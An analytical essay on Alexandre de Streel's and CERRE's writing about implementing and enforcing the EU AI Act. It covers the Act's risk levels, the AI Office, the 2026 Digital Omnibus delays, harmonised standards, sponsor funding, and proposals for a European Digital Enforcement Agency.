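# Alexandre de Streel and CERRE on implementing and enforcing the EU AI Act

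## Who enforces the AI Act, and what de Streel has written about it

Alexandre de Streel is professor of European law at the University of Namur, in Belgium, and academic director of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a not-for-profit think tank in Brussels. He works on the regulation of digital markets, including telecommunications, online platforms, data and the legal questions that artificial intelligence raises. He has also worked for a Belgian deputy prime minister, for Belgium's representation to the European Union and for the European Commission, the EU's executive. His central claim is that how regulators apply a rule, and which regulators do it, matters as much as what the rule says. He has applied this claim to a series of EU digital laws.

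De Streel wrote most bluntly about enforcement in *An Institutional Roadmap to Better Oversee Big Tech and Enforce Platforms Laws* (2021). Borrowing from Bill Clinton, he wrote "it's enforcement stupid", and he called enforcement a frequent weak point of EU law. The study covered two laws then in draft, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on competition around the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), on online content and safety. He expected both to be hard to enforce for reasons that apply at least as well to AI: digital sectors are complex and change fast, and platforms know far more about their own services than regulators do.

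He had said something similar a few months earlier about the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which has been in force since August 2024. As CERRE (2021) reported at the time, de Streel told the news agency AFP that the proposal set "a relatively open framework" and that "everything will depend on how it is interpreted". This brief remark has held up well, because five years later the EU had to postpone the Act's main duties, partly because the standards and guidance meant to explain those duties to firms were not ready.

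### The papers and their supporters

De Streel seems to have written no paper on the AI Act alone. A search of the University of Namur's repository for one leads instead to Lognoul's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), an article by his colleague Michael Lognoul. The publications page University of Namur's *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data & IoT* lists work by de Streel on liability for AI, on the legal duty to explain what a machine-learning system does, and on the uptake of AI in Belgium. His views on the Act therefore come from work on EU digital law as a whole. CERRE's papers on the Act itself are by his colleagues Pierre Larouche, Daniel Schnurr and Zach Meyers. The ones that matter here are these:

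- January 2022: De Streel and Monti's *Improving Institutional Design to Better Supervise Digital Platforms* (2022), on whether national or EU bodies should supervise platforms.
- January 2025: Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel's *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025), on how well the Commission assesses the effects of its laws. The case studies are the DMA, the DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not the AI Act.
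- February 2025: two papers from CERRE's *AI Act Implementation Forum* (2025), one by Larouche on the Act's legal framework and one by Schnurr on its technical requirements for high-risk systems.
- 2025: Meyers's *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an article in the journal *Intereconomics*.
- November 2025: de Streel and Meyers's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), which outlines a European agency for digital regulation.
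- June 2026: CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026), also by de Streel and Meyers, on tensions between EU digital laws and between the bodies that enforce them.

CERRE's members are companies, regulators and universities, and its papers list members that backed them. Both of de Streel's 2025 papers list Amazon, Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and the Irish communications regulator ComReg. The November paper also lists the Greek regulator EETT, the broadcaster Media For Europe and the chipmaker Qualcomm. In 2022 the list included Airbnb, Huawei and Meta, as well as regulators such as France's Arcep and Britain's Ofcom. The usual wording since 2025 is that these members gave "support and/or input", which doesn't show who paid and who only commented.

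On the same pages, CERRE states that it completes all its research in "the strictest academic independence" and that the members bear no responsibility for the contents. CERRE's *Brochure 2026* (2026), addressed to prospective members, repeats that the final content rests with the academic authors. It also offers members early access to emerging findings, tailored briefings and, for those on a project's steering committee, speaking slots at the launch. According to CERRE's *Policy on Transparency and Independence* (2021), members contribute to the work programme as well as to single projects, so they have some say in which questions CERRE takes up.

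Readers have reason to weigh both the funding and the statement. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft have to comply with the laws that these papers assess, and they gain if the EU makes those laws lighter or more predictable. They might also gain from a central regulator, since one advantage of central supervision, according to De Streel and Monti, is that a platform deals with a single authority. ComReg and the other regulators have their own stake in how the EU divides powers between itself and its member states. None of this shows that a sponsor changed a conclusion, and there is some evidence against it on enforcement. The 2021 study had a quite different backer. Greens/EFA's *Better Oversee Big Tech and Enforce Platforms Laws in the EU* (2022), a later posting of the same text, acknowledges money from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, and De Streel argued for strong enforcement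 there as well. His claims about the burden of regulation on firms call for more caution because they align with the sponsors' interests.

### What the Act regulates

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the European Commission's guide, *AI Act*, gives examples of each. The Act bans nine practices at the top level, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, the second level, carry the strictest duties short of a ban. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that is already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Providers of high-risk systems, the firms that develop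 them and put them on the market, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and cybersecurity. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties. Providers of image generators, for example, must mark the output as artificial. All other systems are minimal risk, and the Act imposes few duties on them.

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, separately from these risk levels. All providers of these models have some duties, and those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate the models and assess the risks. A model is classified this way because of its capabilities or because the Commission designates it.

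### Who enforces it

Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid system in which the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and member states enforce most of the rules on AI systems.

Each member state has to name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, together known as national competent authorities. These were due by August 2025, but many states were late. The notifying authority approves independent testing organisations, called "notified bodies", and one of these must assess a surgical robot's AI before the maker can sell it. Once the robot is in hospitals, the market surveillance authority can demand documents, evaluate the system and impose fines. CV-sorting software goes straight to market surveillance because biometric systems are currently the only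 listed uses that may need a notified body, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first amendment to the Act. Banks and police forces may answer to a different authority from other users of AI, and the EU's own institutions answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

At EU level the central body is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency. It supervises general-purpose models and prepares much of the guidance on the Act. Three other bodies advise:

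- The European AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps national authorities to coordinate, but it cannot overrule them.
- The scientific panel consists of independent experts whom the Commission selects. It advises the AI Office, and national authorities on request.
- The advisory forum brings in industry, start-ups, civil society and academia.

Article 99 of the Act sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those of the high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority false or misleading information. The higher figure applies to large firms and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion for a banned practice. Member states write their own penalty rules within these limits, so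 fines for the same breach can differ between countries. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. Only the Commission can impose these fines, and it has had that power since 2 August 2026.

### The instruments that fill in the detail

Much of the Act is written in general terms, and five instruments make it specific enough for a firm to follow. Most of the interpretation de Streel spoke of in 2021 takes place in these instruments.

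- A harmonised standard is a European technical standard; once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a firm following it complies with the requirements it covers.
- A code of practice is a voluntary text that describes how to meet certain duties, and providers of general-purpose models can rely on one that the Commission has judged adequate, though it brings no presumption of compliance.
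- Guidelines set out how the Commission reads the law, without binding anyone.
- A delegated act is a binding measure by which the Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of the Act, and it takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council, where national governments sit, objects.
- A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, before release.

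### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The European Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin dates its entry into force to 27 July in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

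The recitals that the European Parliament and Council adopted give the reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were late, member states were late in setting up their authorities, and firms would have had to comply at much greater cost without either. For the uses listed in Annex III the new date is sixteen months after the old one, and for products under Annex I it is a year later. The main dates are now:

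| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of artificial content by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox running in each member state, alone or jointly with others |
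| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay can have effects long after the duties begin, because a high-risk system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. Selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years.

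Several other changes reduce the burden on firms. Small mid-cap companies, which have just outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized firm, get some of the relief that smaller firms already had, including lower ceilings on most fines. The duty to train staff in AI becomes a duty to support their learning, without having to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Machinery moves largely out of the Act and into its own sectoral law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Where another product law protects people at least as well as the Act, the Commission can limit the overlapping duties by delegated act.

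The Omnibus, however, expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. Under the 2024 text, the AI Office could supervise an AI system when the same provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The new Article 75 makes that competence exclusive and extends it to companies in the same group. It also adds any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the DSA. If a company trains a model and offers its own chatbot based on it, the AI Office now supervises the chatbot. If a software firm in Lyon licenses the same model for a recruitment tool, the French authorities supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model.

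The rule about shared models and systems has exceptions, mostly where a specialised supervisor exists. National authorities still supervise AI in products under Annex I, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, along with certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. They also supervise organisations that use a system ("deployers"), unless the deployer belongs to the same group as the provider.

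Within its field, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, and the Omnibus sets out how it may use them. It can demand information, enter and seal business premises, order a company to give access to its AI system, and accept commitments that then become binding. It can impose fines up to the Act's ceilings and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply. Providers of high-risk systems in this field report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is responsible for it, although notified bodies do the testing.

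A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act or why it will not. The AI Office must also notify the authority concerned before it takes a system off that country's market. The new text provides for the AI Office to have "adequate resources" for these tasks but sets no budget or number of staff. It also leaves the office inside the Commission, which both proposes the EU's digital laws and enforces a growing share of them. De Streel and Meyers want to separate these roles.

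## De Streel's case for proportionate rules and regulators who work with firms

In their November 2025 paper on competitiveness, de Streel and Meyers judged a common criticism of EU digital law overstated, at least for the newer laws. The criticism is that the law is too precautionary, meaning that it restricts a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. Their examples were the DSA's rules for very large platforms and the AI Act's rules on deploying AI. On their reading, both laws require firms to build the law's aims into a service from the start of its design, but leave them some freedom in how to do it and don't dictate the standard they must reach. They call this "responsible innovation".

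De Streel and Meyers argued that even strict rules need not hurt European firms. Europe has high wages and energy costs, so its exporters do best with expensive, specialised goods. High standards can protect these firms at home from cheaper, lower-quality products, though European customers then pay more. High standards may also make buyers trust a new technology, a reason the Commission often gives for regulating. De Streel and Meyers accepted these arguments only where there is evidence for them, because the extra cost may put off more buyers than the extra trust attracts.

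They also argued that lawmakers are tempted to impose heavy duties on sectors where Europe has no companies, because no European firm seems to have anything to lose. Their example is the AI Act negotiations, in which some legislators reconsidered the more onerous proposals only when Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, looked as if it might become a European champion. Mistral had political connections that most start-ups lack. Firms that don't exist yet can't lobby at all, and heavy duties make it harder for them to emerge.

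The two claims are compatible because the first is about the form of the rules on deployment and the second is about how lawmakers bargained over the heaviest proposals. But the first is somewhat generous to the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must meet their duties, though they have some choice in how. A flexible duty can also be expensive, since each firm has to work out for itself how much is enough.

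De Streel and Meyers's remedy is harder to defend. They suggest that thinking ahead may lead to higher standards where European firms are strong and looser ones where they have yet to emerge. Yet a hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants does the same damage whether or not European firms make such tools. They oppose strict rules based merely on the absence of European companies, and the same reasoning counts against lenient rules based on that absence. The Mistral episode, for which they cite no source, is a better argument for studying the effects on future entrants before a vote.

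### Stating what a rule should achieve, then checking

De Streel had worked on that problem in the January 2025 report with Marco Bassini and Mariateresa Maggiolino. They examined the Commission's impact assessments for three other digital laws, so their findings are only a reason to look closely at the AI Act's assessment.

They found the Commission convincing on the values it wanted to protect but much less so on economics. It had significantly underestimated the cost of complying with the GDPR, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. It had also treated some benefits as self-evident, such as higher demand resulting from greater trust. For the DMA, it had said that fairer markets would lead to more research spending, then to innovation, and finally to growth and jobs. The economic model behind the last step could estimate the effects of higher research spending, but it could not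 establish that the DMA would increase that spending.

According to a note in the journal version by Bassini and colleagues, de Streel's co-authors wrote the analysis of the impact assessments, he wrote the section on evaluating laws after they take effect, and all three wrote the recommendations.

The main recommendation is that the Commission should set out each causal link it relies on: what incentive a rule creates, how firms and users will respond, and who benefits. It should separate causes from correlations, and give orders of magnitude where a precise figure would mislead. Evaluators should later test the same links against market data, and lawmakers should correct the rule if a link fails. For recruitment software, the chain might be that developers check their training data, discover biased rankings and correct them, so fewer qualified applicants lose out. An evaluator could measure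 each step, provided someone starts collecting data when the duties begin.

In his own section, de Streel criticised the Commission's 2020 and 2024 reviews of the GDPR for hardly addressing whether the law was effective or worth its cost. He saw a conflict of interest in the Commission evaluating laws it also enforces. He preferred to have the European Court of Auditors or a panel of independent experts evaluate the DMA and DSA.

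The report also recommends that Parliament and the Council assess their own substantial amendments. This applies directly to the AI Act, because lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models after the Commission's proposal. *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), from the think tank Bruegel, takes a compatible view of EU practice in general, concluding that the EU has a solid framework for assessing its laws but that gaps in coverage and quality undermine it.

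### Persuasion first, sanctions last

De Streel and Meyers recommend an "enforcement pyramid", which they take from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts at the base by explaining the rule and trying to persuade the firm to follow it, and moves up towards sanctions only when that fails. De Streel and Meyers expect this approach to encourage firms to set up their own compliance departments and reporting systems, which then do part of the regulator's work.

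Competitors, business customers and users also help with enforcement by reporting breaches and helping the regulator design remedies that suit the market. Independent auditors and civil society groups add expertise and public scrutiny. But under the AI Act, outsiders often see very little. Although a competitor can easily notice that an image generator doesn't mark its output as artificial, a rejected job applicant can't compare her ranking with those of a thousand others.

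Sandboxes are another part of the method, and give firms feedback while they can still change a service. Supervisors can also use AI and large data sets to gather reports, watch markets and detect misconduct early, as some financial supervisors already do. This is easier in finance, however, because banks send their supervisors regular figures, whereas an authority under the AI Act will often see a provider's documents only when it asks for them.

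### Safe harbours with other routes open

In their June 2026 CERRE paper on coherence, de Streel and Meyers favour laws that set outcomes and let firms choose the means. The drawback is that firms are unsure how much they must do to comply, and regulators may respond with long guidance that changes more often than the law. They would therefore let industry standards and regulators' guidelines serve as safe harbours. Firms would know that following these counts as compliance, but could use another method if they can show that it achieves the law's aim.

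The AI Act already works this way for harmonised standards, since they are voluntary and carry a presumption of compliance. The European Commission likewise describes the Act as setting the required results and leaving technical solutions to standards and codes of practice. Guidelines, which are not binding, give weaker protection. They would become real safe harbours only if lawmakers gave them some legal effect or authorities promised not to penalise firms that rely on them.

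De Streel and Meyers admit that flexible rules are more demanding for firms, which must keep examining the effects of their business and stay in dialogue with regulators. They say that firms cannot meet such rules with a "check-box" approach. But a safe harbour encourages that approach, since a firm that has met the standard has little legal reason to keep examining its effects. Guidance does not always bring certainty either. Bassini (2025) wrote in *Regulate to Compete* that the Commission's guidelines on banned practices and on the definition of an AI system added complexity without always reducing doubt.

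### What the standards and guidelines have to settle

According to CERRE's summary of his February 2025 paper, Pierre Larouche, a law professor in Montréal, asked the Commission for a balanced and proper assessment of proposed standards and codes of practice. He also wanted it to spell out what "responsible innovation" means for dealings between firms and authorities. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* objects that heavy reliance on standards and internal assessments shifts regulatory power to private actors. Larouche's first request partly answers that objection. The Commission can refuse a weak standard, which would protect weak systems, but it depends on standards bodies to write a better one.

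The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2025), a professor of information systems in Regensburg, recommended comparing a system's accuracy with that of people and with the technical state of the art. These benchmarks can conflict, since a CV filter may make fewer mistakes than a recruiter but more than rival software. For transparency, Schnurr distinguished information about a system's capabilities, about its risks and their severity, and about how far people can interpret it. He also wanted guidelines and standards for specific areas of risk, and monitoring after sale.

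AI systems change after sale too, and a "substantial modification" can create new legal duties. Schnurr examines this problem in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which summarises that paper and a companion, recommends that the AI Office publish practical criteria and examples so that new duties follow real changes in risk, not minor technical adjustments. It also recommends that suppliers pass on information through existing contracts and disclose the most sensitive material only to regulators. A provider would then not have to trace every company whose data or model went into its product.

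The Commission has used computing power to decide when a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself. It set the thresholds fairly high and expects few firms to meet them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, questioned such measures. Technological neutrality is the principle that the law should treat technologies with the same function alike. The 2024 text presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Such thresholds may lock in particular technologies and business models and may miss the true level of risk, according to CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*. For instance, a developer might train a small model on the output of a large one and keep much of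 the large model's capability. Thresholds do let a firm know in advance whether a duty is likely to apply, and a test of capabilities would provide less certainty. Amazon and Microsoft, which develop large models, are among the members that gave the paper "support and/or input".

### The late standards and guidelines

This approach assumes that firms have the standards and guidelines before the duties start. In 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC expected to finish most of the AI standards only around the turn of the year, for duties due to begin in August 2026. On 30 September 2025 their technical board postponed new AI projects outside the Commission's request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC reported in December that the Commission had proposed in November to link the start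 of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The amendment that lawmakers adopted sets fixed dates instead.

The Commission was also required to give firms guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. It published a draft on 19 May, with practical examples for different sectors. Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded* notes that nobody has yet defined the "significant change" in design that ends the exemption for systems already on the market. On 22 June 2026, CERRE said the AI Office was still developing the guidelines that would determine how the high-risk rules work in practice.

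These delays expose a weakness in the outcome-based law de Streel prefers. When a standard is late, firms have a duty but no agreed way to meet it. Authorities have the same problem. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) found few concrete methods for checking whether a system meets the Act's requirements, and said this contributes to uneven readiness across member states. More prescriptive rules would have depended less on the standards bodies, but they would probably have become outdated sooner.

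### An illustration: one recruitment tool

A hypothetical French firm with twenty employees and a turnover of €4 million plans to launch a tool in early 2028 that ranks job applicants' CVs.

1. **Guidance.** The firm reads the Commission's guidelines and learns that its tool is high-risk. The French authority answers its questions about the documents it must keep.
2. **Standard.** It follows harmonised standards for risk management and data quality, and authorities presume that it meets those requirements. For accuracy it chooses its own method, a comparison with experienced recruiters, and has to show that this is good enough.
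3. **Sandbox.** The firm tests the tool with one employer under the authority's supervision. The test reveals that the tool marks down people with career breaks, and the firm corrects this before launch.
4. **Warning.** A year later the firm retrains the tool and the fault returns. A trade union complains. The authority asks for the test results, explains the breach and sets a date for correcting it.
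5. **Fine.** The firm ignores the date. The authority can now fine it up to €120,000, which is 3% of its turnover, because smaller firms face the lower of the Act's two ceilings.

The example works only if the standards exist by then and the authority has staff who can judge the firm's own accuracy test. The retraining in the fourth step also raises Schnurr's question of whether the change was large enough to create new duties before the updated tool went on sale.

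### The cost to small firms

Small firms may find even this too expensive. For the study behind OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute interviewed 23 AI providers in the EU, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Applying a single technical standard can take six to twelve months. Under the timetable at the time, firms would have had about six months in all but needed at least twelve, according to the copy of the study that OECD lists. The study also describes significant yearly costs and unbalanced participation and influence in standards committees. Both organisations represent companies that benefit from longer deadlines, and the interviews covered only providers, so the study is better evidence of the firms' difficulties than of the right level of protection.

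The imbalance matters most for de Streel's argument. If large companies have more say over a standard, it may suit their products and budgets. A small firm may legally use another method, but it must then prove that the method works, which could cost more than following the standard. This option is therefore most useful to firms with large legal and technical departments. CERRE similarly warned in its June paper that big global firms cope with unclear rules more easily than smaller ones.

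Lawmakers have met part of the objection. The German industry association Bitkom asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, and the Omnibus gave firms a shorter delay. Extra time helps only if the standards arrive well before the new dates, and it doesn't reduce the yearly cost of following the standards. Shorter standards, free advice and places in sandboxes would help a firm of twenty people more than a further postponement, and would fit de Streel's method better. Postponement also leaves applicants without the Act's protection.

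### Whether large firms could use cooperation to delay

The opposite danger is that a large company keeps talking to the regulator while still earning money from a product that breaks the rules. De Streel and Meyers themselves provide some evidence for this worry, though it concerns governments rather than companies. The Commission has brought fewer cases against member states that break single market rules. It opened 529 in 2023, the lowest number in ten years. The Commission argues that collaboration often works better than legal action, but De Streel and Meyers found limited evidence that the softer approach had been effective.

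The Commission should find it easier to move up the pyramid against a company than against a member state, because it doesn't need companies' votes to pass its laws. But large firms have other ways to gain time. They know more about their systems than the regulator does, and CERRE's paper warns that they can exploit unresolved tensions between laws, for example by stressing one policy objective to undermine another. An AI provider could answer a request for access to its system with an argument about privacy or security, and the regulator would have to examine even a weak argument.

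Persuasion works on such a firm only if delay costs it more than compliance. The AI Office's new periodic penalties could make delay the more expensive choice, since they can reach almost €14 million a day for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. De Streel and Meyers set no time limit for the stage of guidance and persuasion, and their proposal needs one. If the regulator announced at the start how long each stage could last, a small firm would still have time to correct an honest mistake, and a large one would gain much less by prolonging the talks.

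## De Streel's case for coordinated regulators and a European agency

A regulator can keep to such time limits more easily when it is the only one dealing with the company, but a company that sells AI in Europe can face several. In their June 2026 paper for CERRE, de Streel and Meyers write that more than 270 national and EU authorities deal with the digital sector, a figure they take from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) gives a newer count of 315 bodies and 171 laws. No company is likely to deal with all of them, so coordination matters most among the few authorities with a stake in the same product.

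Authorities that apply the same law in different countries usually cooperate through networks, such as the one for competition authorities. Cooperation between authorities that apply different laws is only beginning, according to de Streel and Meyers. These authorities have different professional cultures, and legal limits often stop them from sharing evidence. Their laws rarely contradict each other outright, but the aims can conflict even when a firm can obey both laws, which can lead the authorities to disagree. For example, the DMA requires large platforms to open up to rivals, while the Cyber Resilience Act requires operating systems to meet a minimum level of security. The DMA has exemptions for security, but lawmakers never settled whether a small security risk can outweigh a large gain in competition.

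*DMA Regulatory Interplays* (de Streel and Monti, 2026) describes a recent case of duplicated enforcement involving an AI assistant. Italy's competition authority investigated Meta for building its own assistant into WhatsApp and shutting rival chatbots out of the WhatsApp service for businesses. It imposed interim measures on the business service because it feared that users would get used to Meta's assistant and not switch later. The Commission followed in December 2025 with its own case, covering every EU country except Italy. De Streel and Monti call the duplication inefficient, since the two authorities now have to agree on a remedy, and they think the Commission could have taken the lead.

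### The Commission's conflicting roles

De Streel and Meyers listed six roles for the Commission in their November 2025 paper. The Commission proposes laws, acts increasingly like a government, directs industrial policy, polices member states' compliance with single market rules, regulates large technology firms and evaluates its own laws. Some of these roles conflict. The Commission may hesitate to take a government to court when it needs that government's vote for a new law, and it negotiates with foreign governments whose companies it regulates. De Streel had already objected to the Commission evaluating its own laws.

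The last of these conflicts matters most for the AI Act, because American companies develop many of the largest general-purpose models. EU law often requires national regulators to be independent of both politicians and the firms they supervise, but it gives no such protection when the Commission regulates. The Commission answers to the European Parliament and, according to CERRE's June paper, increasingly bargains with powerful member states. De Streel and Meyers cite a 2022 speech in which Didier Reynders, then the justice commissioner, said the Commission could not enforce data protection law as it would the DMA and DSA, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority for that.

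De Streel and Meyers base their argument on incentives and cite no AI Act decision that politics has distorted. They could hardly have cited one, because the AI Office did not gain its power to fine providers of general-purpose models until two months after their June paper came out.

De Streel and Meyers suggest two ways to reorganise the Commission itself. It could have separate teams for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy or, more drastically, be split into a political executive, a regulatory authority and an agency that makes member states follow single market rules. Separate teams would be much easier to set up, but they would still work for the same commissioners.

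### What changed after 2022

Many of these ideas go back to *Improving EU Institutional Design to Better Supervise Digital Platforms*, a 2022 report by de Streel and Giorgio Monti, a professor of competition law at Tilburg. The report compared three ways of enforcing EU law on platforms. Under the GDPR, the regulator in a company's home country takes the lead for the whole EU. Under consumer law, each country's regulator acts on its own territory. In some competition cases, the Commission acts for the whole EU. Monti and de Streel doubted that a home-country regulator would ever have enough capacity to supervise the largest platforms alone, or enough reason to protect users in other countries.

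Monti and de Streel asked lawmakers to let authorities exchange confidential information, create procedures for joint investigations, and give weight to the recommendations of regulators' networks, for instance by making national regulators follow them or explain why not. They accepted that the Commission should enforce the DMA and DSA at first, and suggested considering a separate "European Platform Authority" after some years of experience. De Streel was firmer in the announcement of the CERRE report, saying that in the long term "a separate authority would be better" to guarantee independence.

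Coordination has grown since then. The DMA created a High-Level Group of regulators, and forums of national regulators have appeared in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, partly on a British model. In October 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together. De Streel's plans for an agency have expanded even more. The authority he proposed in 2022 would have covered only the largest platforms, and its possible tasks included the DMA, the DSA, consumer law and the GDPR. By June 2026 he was proposing an agency that would take over the Commission's enforcement of all EU digital laws, including the AI Act.

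### Closer coordination

De Streel and Meyers's moderate option keeps the existing authorities and makes it easier for them to cooperate. Lawmakers would give them a legal power to exchange evidence, including material covered by data protection or intellectual property law. Regulators would write more joint guidelines, and lawmakers might also require them to consult each other before starting enforcement action. De Streel and Monti add a permanent secretariat to support the work.

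Coordination could naturally start with the High-Level Group, which brings together five European networks of competition, consumer, data protection, telecoms and media regulators. De Streel and Meyers object that it covers only the DMA, discusses policy but not individual cases, works with little transparency and leaves the agenda largely to the Commission. They would extend it to all digital laws, let it take up individual cases and add the cybersecurity authorities. To cover the AI Act, it would also need to add the European AI Board, which is not one of the five networks.

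The DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that five laws bear on manipulative design, including in AI interfaces: the AI Act, the DSA, the DMA, the GDPR and the directive on unfair commercial practices. The members wanted consistent standards for what companies must disclose and noted that the laws lack consistent terms for AI, but their conclusion was only to "explore possible mechanisms" of cooperation. The group endorsed the paper in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Fifth meeting of the Digital Markets Act High-Level Group* (2025), eight months after the sub-group meeting that began the work. It moved a little closer to casework in March 2026, when its members exchanged updates on DMA investigations, with a focus on AI and cloud services, as the European Commission's *Sixth meeting of the Digital Markets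 Act High-Level Group* (2026) records.

Joint guidelines let regulators hear evidence and choose between competing aims before a dispute makes everyone defensive. The draft guidelines on the DMA and GDPR are a modest start. De Streel and Meyers find them long and incomplete, and de Streel and Monti add that a company can't tell whether following the draft's suggestions counts as compliance. A Commission spokesperson expected the final version by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026).

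A duty to consult would do more than guidelines to prevent parallel cases, but a harmful product would stay on sale while one authority waited for four others to reply. Lawmakers would need to set a short deadline for replies and exempt urgent cases. Small authorities can also attend only so many meetings. De Streel and Monti warn that regulators are already short of staff and that more networks could weaken enforcement. The June paper suggests merging some of the forums and inviting different authorities according to the subject, which seems the better course.

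### The European Digital Enforcement Agency

The radical option is a "European System of Digital Regulators" with two tiers. At the top would be the European Digital Enforcement Agency. De Streel and Meyers would form it by combining BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, with the European Board for Digital Services, which coordinates national authorities under the DSA. They describe its main parts as follows:

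- A small executive board would have extensive powers. Member states would appoint its full-time members and the European Parliament would confirm them, but the members would act independently.
- A management board would consist of the heads of the national digital regulators, who would act in a personal capacity and not for their own authorities.
- A stakeholder committee would represent regulated firms, their competitors, business customers and users.
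- A Board of Appeal would hear challenges to the agency's decisions, and a company could then go to the Court of Justice of the EU.

The lower tier would consist of national digital regulators, which could grow out of each country's telecoms regulator and DSA coordinator. They would handle complaints, resolve disputes and check that firms comply with the agency's decisions. They could also keep direct enforcement powers over smaller firms.

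The case for dividing firms by size comes from the 2022 report. A large platform usually runs much the same service everywhere, so one expert regulator can examine it once, and local companies and governments find a central body harder to influence. But a central regulator knows less about local markets, centralisation keeps countries from trying different approaches, and people in different countries may want different rules. Monti and de Streel thought these preferences probably differ most where a law protects fundamental rights, as the AI Act partly does.

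This division would change how the AI Act now allocates cases. A large software company that sells a recruitment tool across Europe on a licensed model could move from national supervisors to the agency. A start-up that trains a small model and offers its own chatbot could move to national supervisors. The June paper does not set a threshold for a large firm, but in 2022 Monti and de Streel suggested using turnover, market value, monthly users and presence in several member states.

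The national tier fits the Act less well. Telecoms regulators have little experience of surgical robots or credit scoring, and the Act often leaves such systems to specialised authorities. In a footnote, De Streel and Meyers mention a hybrid in which the new agency works with a network of separate national regulators instead of merging them. This would be more practical for AI.

Monti and de Streel's model is the supervision of banks in the euro area. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks, 114 of them in July 2021, with over 80% of the area's banking assets. Joint teams of ECB and national staff do the daily work, and national authorities supervise smaller banks. Monti and de Streel found that this arrangement reduced banks' influence over their supervisors and gave supervisors a view of each bank's whole business. However, differences in language and working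 culture persisted, and the supervision of smaller banks remained less consistent. They also noted that governments gave up control of their banks only in an extreme crisis, so poor enforcement by national regulators may not be enough to persuade governments to accept their proposal.

### Staff, engineers and money

The papers are much less specific about resources. The June paper calls for "sufficient human and financial resources" but doesn't give a budget or a number of posts. It also doesn't explain what would happen to the AI Office's staff, even though neither BEREC nor the digital services board was set up to evaluate AI models.

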